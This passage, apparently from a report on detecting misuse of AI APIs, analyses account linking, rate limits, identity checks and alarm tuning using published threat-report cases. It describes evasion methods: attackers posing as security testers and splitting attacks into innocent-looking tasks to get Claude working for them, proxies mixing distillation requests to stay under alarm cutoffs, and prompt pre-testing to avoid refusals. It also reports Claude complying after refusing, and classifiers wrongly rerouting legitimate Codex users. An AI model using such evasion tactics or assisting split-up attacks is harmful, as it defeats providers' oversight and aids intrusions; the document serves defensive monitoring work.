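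Adding up weak evidence in this way can be very effective. Suppose honest accounts average 0.5 flagged requests a week, abusive ones average 1.5, and flags are independent. An alarm that suspends any account with at least two flags in a week would catch 44 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly suspend 9 percent of the honest ones. A cluster of 100 accounts would average 50 flags a week if the accounts were honest and 150 if they were abusive. A cutoff of 100 flags would therefore misclassify fewer than 1 in 10,000 clusters of either kind.

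Social networks have used similar methods against groups of fake and stolen accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that groups accounts that act similarly at about the same time over a sustained period. At Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns within a month, or roughly 1,700 accounts per campaign. These counts don't show how many accounts the system missed. Comparing accounts may be harder for an AI provider, because two customers rarely send exactly the same prompt, whereas thousands of fake accounts may all like the same page.

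Linking accounts also makes rate limits more effective. If the provider puts all N accounts in one cluster and applies a single limit to it, the ceiling falls from N(rT + b) to rT + b. If it misses some links and splits the accounts into m clusters, the ceiling is m(rT + b). Imperfect linking can still help a lot, since grouping 20,000 accounts into 50 clusters lowers the ceiling by a factor of 400.

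### The similarity cutoff

The similarity cutoff in step 3 is usually fitted too. A provider can choose it by comparing accounts it knows belong together with accounts it believes are unrelated. Like any cutoff fitted to labelled cases, it may miss networks unlike those the provider has already found.

False links are a serious problem because there are so many pairs of accounts. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the provider wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, it creates about 500,000 false links, and each account has one on average. Below that average, false links produce only small clusters, but above it they start to join a large share of all accounts into a single cluster, by a standard result about random graphs. With an average of two false links per account, about 80 percent of accounts would be in that cluster.

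Slightly lowering the similarity cutoff can therefore make the graph useless. The provider can guard against this by requiring each account to match several members of a cluster, but it will then miss networks whose accounts have only a few details in common.

The random-graph calculation assumes that false links are scattered evenly, but in practice they concentrate among people who share something innocent. Consider two accounts on the same university network that send similar prompts on the same evening. If the signals are independent, the provider can estimate the odds of common control by multiplying

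odds = prior odds × network × timing × content.

Each of the last three factors is how many times more common a match is among accounts under common control than among unrelated accounts. With prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and factors of 100, 50 and 200, the odds of common control become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent.

But the two accounts may belong to students on the same course with an essay due at midnight. Matching times and prompts are common among unrelated students on that network, so the correct factors for timing and content might be only 2 and 5, which would lower the odds to 1 in 100. The provider wrongly counted one explanation, the shared course, as three separate pieces of evidence.

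A provider can also link accounts correctly and still mistake an ordinary company for an abuser. A firm may hold several accounts, pay for them with one card and send all its traffic through one office network. If the firm is large, its total use and number of flags will also be high simply because of its size, so the provider needs to compare it with other groups of linked accounts of similar size.

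A mistake about a cluster of accounts can affect every account in it at once. When Anthropic wrongly suspended the accounts of the payments company Belo, staff couldn't switch to a colleague's account. Anthropic hasn't said whether it used account linking in that case.

Resellers are probably the hardest case, because the people who control the accounts aren't the people who write the requests. Anthropic reports that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. A provider that correctly identifies such a network still doesn't know who is responsible for a given request.

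Mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones also makes them harder to detect. Suppose 80 percent of a laboratory's distillation requests follow a repetitive pattern, compared with 2 percent of ordinary requests, and the alarm flags any cluster in which more than 20 percent of requests are repetitive. If the proxy mixes one distillation request with every nine ordinary ones, only 9.8 percent of the requests are repetitive and the alarm does not go off. The provider could count repetitive requests instead of measuring their share, but then a large, legitimate reseller could exceed the cutoff through volume alone.

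Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, according to Anthropic. A provider that links those companies' accounts to a proxy network and bans every account in it will cut off the victims along with the thieves. The provider would do better to cancel the stolen keys and help their owners replace them.

Linking accounts also affects estimates of a campaign's size. Anthropic's June letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, while its September report gives over 151 million for May to July, a period that partly overlaps with the one the letter covers. Alibaba may have sent far more requests after the letter, or Anthropic may have later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

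### Making accounts harder to replace

Banning accounts does little good if the abuser can replace them just as quickly. If an abuser opens u new accounts a day and each lasts L days on average, the number active at any time settles at

N = uL.

A network that opens 1,000 accounts a day and keeps each for 20 days has 20,000 active accounts. The provider can reduce this to 5,000 either by finding each account within five days or by making accounts so hard to open that the network can add only 250 a day.

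Banning accounts as soon as they are found shows the abuser which ones the provider has discovered, so it isn't always best. Anthropic reports that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. It now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. But abuse continues while the provider waits, and a 24-hour delay on Alibaba's busiest day would have allowed nearly three million more exchanges.

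A provider could require a deposit that customers get back after a few months of good behaviour. An abuser can spend prepaid credit on the requests they wanted anyway, but would forfeit a deposit if caught. If the abusers in the February case had forfeited $50 on each of 24,000 accounts, they would have lost $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. That might stop somebody reselling cheap access, but probably not a well-funded laboratory. A deposit deters much less when the abuser pays with a stolen card. Even a refundable $50 can be an obstacle for honest customers, particularly students and people in poorer countries, and some would lose it to false alarms.

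**Slower growth of limits.** Suppose the provider takes ten days to find and ban an abusive account. If new accounts can send 1,000 requests a day, an abuser needs 1,600 of them to send 16 million requests. If new accounts can send only 100 a day, the abuser needs 16,000. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. But neither measure would affect accounts that send six requests a day, and a stolen key has whatever limit its owner had already earned. Low starting limits may also force an honest business that launches a popular product on its first day to turn users away.

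Identity checks can raise the cost of each account more than a small deposit does, because passports are harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers. If a provider has a million legitimate accounts and flags 1 percent of them, it asks 10,000 people for identification. If 5 percent of people asked can't or won't provide it, 500 lose access, compared with 50,000 if the provider checks everyone.

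Those who refuse may have good reasons. A journalist or dissident may not want any company to connect their name with their questions, some people have no accepted documents, and a database of passport scans could attract thieves. Determined abusers can get round the checks with false identities or a front company. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, and a registered company may well have genuine documents. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra burden falls partly on the groups those programmes were meant to help.

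**Sharing between companies.** A network banned by one provider can reuse its cards and identities at another. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says that industry partners helped confirm some of its February findings. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If sharing cuts the number of companies where an abuser can use each identity from four to one, the identity cost per account rises fourfold.

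Competition law may limit how far this can go, since it restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors. RANE's *U.S., China* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules so that American AI companies can share information about distillation. But there is a legitimate concern that a few large companies that agree on whom to exclude could shut a customer or a smaller rival out of most of the market.

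Sharing also spreads mistakes. If three companies each independently suspend 0.1 percent of honest customers by mistake, and each acts on the others' bans, about 0.3 percent of honest customers who use all three will lose access to all of them. Privacy is a problem even if the companies exchange only hashed identifiers. There are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so a computer can reverse a simple hash by trying every one.

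A company can limit the damage by treating another company's report as evidence, not as an instruction to suspend the account. Suppose an account has a 0.1 percent probability of abuse, and such reports are 100 times as common for abusive accounts as for honest ones. The report raises the probability to about 9 percent. Given the costs in the earlier table of responses, that would justify human review but not immediate suspension.

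## What developers' reports show about alarms and their revision

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing misuse they found and stopped, and Google published a tracker of distillation attempts in 2026. The threat reports are some of the best public evidence of how providers discover abuse. They usually also mention how the company changed its detection afterwards, but rarely in more than a sentence or two.

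### How the abuse came to light

The first of the table's eight cases comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the other seven come from the company's September 2026 threat report. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for a group that misuses AI.

| Case | First signal | How long it ran | What Anthropic did | What it changed in its detection |
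|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, cyber espionage | Sustained attack activity | Not stated | Banned accounts over ten days and notified victims and authorities | Improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping early detection |
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | Not stated | Removed the account and the organisation behind it | Built automated detections for similar behaviour |
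| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | Removed the account and the organisation behind it | Built detections for the same behaviour |
| A French advertising agency's fake news sites | Near-identical articles published within three minutes | Not stated | Banned the account and the organisation | Added detection methods for the same behaviour |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Not stated | Not stated | Banned the accounts | Built detections to catch the actor's return |
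| AI platform for virus researchers | A classifier blocked a grant application | Not stated | Banned the accounts and helped take down relay networks | Not stated in detail |
| Hacktivist attacks on European political parties | Not stated | A month, on stolen API keys | Disrupted the activity (details not stated) | Not stated in detail |
| Dating apps run with AI personas | Not stated | At least two weeks | Banned the accounts and organisations | Not stated |

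Anthropic doesn't name a request count as the first signal in any of these cases, although "sustained" activity in the espionage case comes close. Simple usage alarms may still be useful. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and a report about a few dozen unusual operations wouldn't mention an account that an alarm caught on its first day.

The dating apps are an example of abuse that neither volume nor content reveals. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks, an average of 117 a minute. If each message took one request, that rate is well within the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic now allows a single organisation in its lowest standard tier. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

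Sometimes a provider catches an account with a rule meant for something else. Two researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins, some of which could have been harmful. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic instead banned the researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions.

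OpenAI's recent cases also involve signals other than volume. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much larger operation, built around a self-described expert community based in Israel. In October, OpenAI reported on an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to refine articles and pitch them to real news outlets under invented names. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. No volume cutoff could distinguish that rate, about one and a half articles a week, from an ordinary freelance journalist's.

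### Request rates and timing in the GTG-1002 case

The most detailed public case of an attacker using a provider's model at machine speed is GTG-1002, a group Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

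The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. These tactics got them past Claude's training long enough to launch the campaign, before "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection".

Anthropic's online summary at first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is roughly a thousand times lower. The difference matters for an alarm because thousands of requests per second from one customer would far exceed any of the standard API limits described earlier, while five per second, for example, is only 300 a minute, or 7.5 percent of what Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows. Anthropic calls the attackers' request rates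 physically impossible, meaning no person could work that fast. A legitimate coding agent can, so the speed proves only that a program was sending the requests.

The ten days in the report are how long Anthropic investigated the attack after detecting it in mid-September 2025, not how long it took to detect it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it went unnoticed.

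The report gives some idea of how fast an alarm would need to be. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. An alarm that adds up flagged requests once a day could easily go off after the data was gone. Alarms had no more time to work with by September 2026. Anthropic describes a different group that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

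Anthropic improved its classifiers after GTG-1002 but published no cutoffs or error rates from before or after the change. It later reported that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. That could mean the new detection caught more of these attackers, many more people were trying, or both.

### Selection in the reports

Threat reports contain only abuse that somebody detected. Suppose 100 campaigns are noisy and 100 are quiet, and a provider catches 80 percent of the noisy ones and 5 percent of the quiet ones. Its reports would then draw on 85 campaigns, 94 percent of them noisy. Readers and the people who tune the alarm might both conclude that most abuse is noisy.

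The companies then choose which detected cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Larger samples reduce the bias from this choice, but they still leave out misuse that the companies didn't detect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a much broader set than a few case studies, but all 832 accounts in it were ones that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

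A single company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages. Someone who asks one model for a harmless-looking translation may be using another for the rest of the operation.

The companies have an interest in looking good, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts, but the September report includes some unflattering details. In one group of Chinese surveillance cases, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into smaller pieces. The nine-in-ten figure is about the closest the report comes to an error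 rate, and it is a poor substitute. If the ten requests were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the refusal rate would run from about 55 to 99.7 percent. The figure also measures only the model's refusals, and an alarm might have flagged the account whether or not Claude refused.

Outside tips could provide a much better estimate of what alarms miss. Whenever a provider receives a tip that proves correct, it can check whether its alarm had already flagged the account. If the alarm had flagged 30 of 50 such accounts, the estimated detection rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 74 percent. The provider could publish this figure without revealing its cutoffs. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of abuse that outsiders notice. Journalists can find fake news sites because they are public, but a stolen database may never come to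 anyone's attention.

### The rerouting of Codex users

Threat reports contain little about honest customers, but an episode at OpenAI in February 2026 shows how an alarm can affect them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. On 5 February, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its automated monitors might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". When the monitors detected suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills.

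Some users noticed they had been switched to another model before they saw any notice in the product. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon, so they turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The problem later came back, even though the customer had by then verified their identity with OpenAI. In another thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out.

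The log is good evidence of which model answered, but it doesn't record why. The customer only suspected the cybersecurity checks and didn't describe the work that might have set them off. OpenAI's explanation makes that suspicion plausible. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It asks users to report mistakes through a feedback command and says they can regain access by verifying their identity. A test version of the command-line tool had begun notifying users when OpenAI rerouted them, and OpenAI promised the same for its other products within days.

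On its page, OpenAI doesn't say how many users it wrongly rerouted, only that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". That could still be a lot of people. If it meant 0.1 percent of traffic on a service with a million users, and the affected users sent average amounts, OpenAI would have rerouted 1,000 of them. The phrase also covers both correct and mistaken flags, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

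OpenAI recognised that identity verification wouldn't suit everyone, and it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The plan changes what happens after a flag, but it's unclear whether OpenAI also changed a cutoff.

Checking each request separately can disrupt honest users much less than restricting whole accounts. Suppose a developer sends 200 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. A request-level check reroutes only those requests to a weaker model. An account-level rule that reroutes everything after three flags in 24 hours would affect the developer about 0.1 percent of the time. But if a security researcher sends the same number of requests and the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent, the request-level check reroutes only that 2 percent, while the account-level rule keeps the researcher on the weaker model about 76 percent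 of the time.

The drawback of a request-level check is that it can miss an attack split into requests that each look innocent, as in the GTG-1002 case. If an attacker needs 1,000 requests and the classifier flags 5 percent of them, a request-level check lets about 950 through, and the attacker can reword the rest. An account-level rule with a limit of three flags would act after about 60 requests on average.

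A provider can combine request-level checks for weak evidence with human review of accounts that have many flags. OpenAI evidently still uses account-level evidence, since its cybersecurity checks for the API sometimes act on whole organisations or end users.

### Tuning an alarm after an incident

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) says that every operation the company disrupts helps it refine its defences. Anthropic says much the same after almost every case. Learning from incidents is sensible, but a single incident gives very little information about where to set a cutoff.

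Suppose a provider misses an abusive account that had 12 flagged requests, because its cutoff was 20. It lowers the cutoff to 11, which would have caught the account. After the next miss it lowers the cutoff again, so that the cutoff always sits just below the lowest score of any known abuser. If the n known cases and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution, the next abuser has the lowest score of all with probability

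1/(n + 1).

After one incident, the new cutoff would therefore miss the next abuser about half the time, and after nine it would still miss one in ten. Real results will probably be worse, because the known cases were easier to find. This policy can also only lower the cutoff, however high the false-alarm rate gets. A missed attack leads to an investigation and a report, while the false alarms from a lower cutoff are spread across many customers, each with a small complaint. The Codex users got an explanation partly because several of them complained in public.

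Providers more often describe their changes as detections for an actor's "behavioural signature", a combination of features that marks the actor's work. These detections have the same problem. An engineer who lists 20 features of an incident could require any of more than a million combinations of them. Every combination would have caught the incident, so the incident gives no reason to prefer one to another.

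In the invented example below, each feature appears in 10 percent of honest accounts and 70 percent of new abusive ones, and the features are independent.

| Features the rule requires | Original incident | New abusers caught | Honest accounts flagged, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 70% | 100,000 |
| 3 | Caught | 34% | 1,000 |
| 6 | Caught | 12% | 1 |

Anthropic's cases show how hard the choice can be, although the company doesn't publish the criteria for its new detections. The Bangladeshi actor's program sent Claude requests for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A rule that flagged exactly those numbers would flag almost no one else, but the actor could evade it by asking for 14 headlines. The Kenyan actor asked for batches of exactly 50 posts and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. A rule that flagged batches of 50 promotional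 posts might catch similar political campaigns, along with many ordinary marketing agencies.

Narrow rules are still useful because abusers often come back. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned an actor who had returned to its platform after a ban, and OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes the return of a likely Russian influence operation. The people behind the virus-research platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans. A rule with many required features will flag few honest customers, so a provider can reasonably introduce it on the day of an incident and give it an expiry date. Lowering a general cutoff affects everybody, so it should wait for tests.

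A fall in flags after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. The virus-research platform began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if the platform sent Claude a prompt Claude would normally refuse. As a result, Anthropic would have seen fewer dangerous requests from the platform even though the research continued.

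### Replaying old traffic

The quickest way to test a revised alarm is to run the new rule on stored records of past traffic and count what it would have flagged.

1. Fix the new rule before looking at the results.
2. Choose a period of stored traffic that includes ordinary accounts and as many known cases of abuse as possible, not just the latest one.
3. Calculate each account's score hour by hour, using only information the provider had at the time.
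4. Note when the rule would first have flagged each abusive account.
5. Compare the accounts it flags with those the old rule flagged, and review a sample of the differences.

The third step prevents the common mistake of replaying an incident through a classifier that the provider has since trained on it. That classifier will detect the incident much more easily than it would have at the time. The fourth step is needed because a late alarm may be useless. If an intrusion takes three hours, a rule that goes off after two hours is much better than one that goes off after 20, though both would count as successes in a simple tally.

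Staff can review far fewer accounts by checking only those on which the old and new rules differ. Suppose the old rule flags 10,000 accounts and the new one flags 10,500, with 9,800 in common. The new rule adds 700 accounts and drops 200. If staff review 100 of the added accounts and find three abusive ones, the best estimate is that the 700 include 21 abusers and 679 false alarms. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of abusers runs from about four to 60. Staff should also review the 200 dropped accounts, in case the new rule misses abusers that the old one caught.

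OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6, described earlier, was a related kind of replay because it tested a new model on old conversations. Anthropic has also searched past traffic for abuse. In 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of hostile states, it counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them harmless civilian work. That search can find cases the alarms missed, but it doesn't give a miss rate for customers in general because Anthropic chose where to look.

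A replay is limited by what the records contain. The virus-research platform used a service with zero data retention, so there would have been no stored text on which to test a new content rule. Past bans also leave gaps in the records. Like log mode, a replay can't show how users will respond to the new rule.

### Later data and simulated abuse

A provider should also hold back some later cases for testing. For example, it could design the rule using incidents up to June and test it on those from July onwards. Running the rule in log mode also tests it on later honest traffic.

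To test a rule, the provider has to hold back whole campaigns, not individual accounts. The Bangladeshi actor rotated through 29 accounts. If a provider designed a rule using 20 of them and tested it on the other nine, the rule would probably catch all nine, because the same person was running the same program on each. That is little more evidence than catching one account. If the rule instead caught all five of five separate campaigns that weren't used to design it, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 48 to 100 percent. That range is wide, but it applies to new abuse.

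Because there are so few real campaigns, providers can add simulated ones, in which staff or outside testers pose as abusers. Repeating the original attack would only test whether the rule catches that attack, so the testers should vary it in ways a real abuser might, such as working more slowly, splitting a task across sessions or changing the cover story.

Attackers may run far more tests than the provider does. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If one technique in 1,000 works, a provider that tries 100 has a 90 percent chance of finding none that work, while a lab that tries 12,000 can expect to find 12. Providers can narrow this gap by automating their tests.

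### A record of each change

After a few years of incidents, an alarm may contain dozens of special rules and adjusted cutoffs that nobody fully remembers. For each change, the provider should record the old and new rules, the incident that prompted the change, the data used to test it and the number of flags expected under the new rule. The provider should also name the person responsible and set a date to review the change.

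The expected number of flags is probably the most useful entry. If the replay predicted 700 extra flags a week and the alarm produces 2,100, staff can see that the test traffic was unrepresentative or that customers have changed. Without the prediction, they might mistake 2,100 flags for a successful crackdown. When the provider updates a classifier, staff can also use the record to find and retest every cutoff that depends on its output.

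Developers could publish much of this in their threat reports. Anthropic could report how much earlier its improved classifiers would have caught GTG-1002, and how many more accounts of honest users they flagged in testing. OpenAI could report how many Codex users successfully challenged their rerouting. Publishing these figures would not reveal the cutoffs to abusers.
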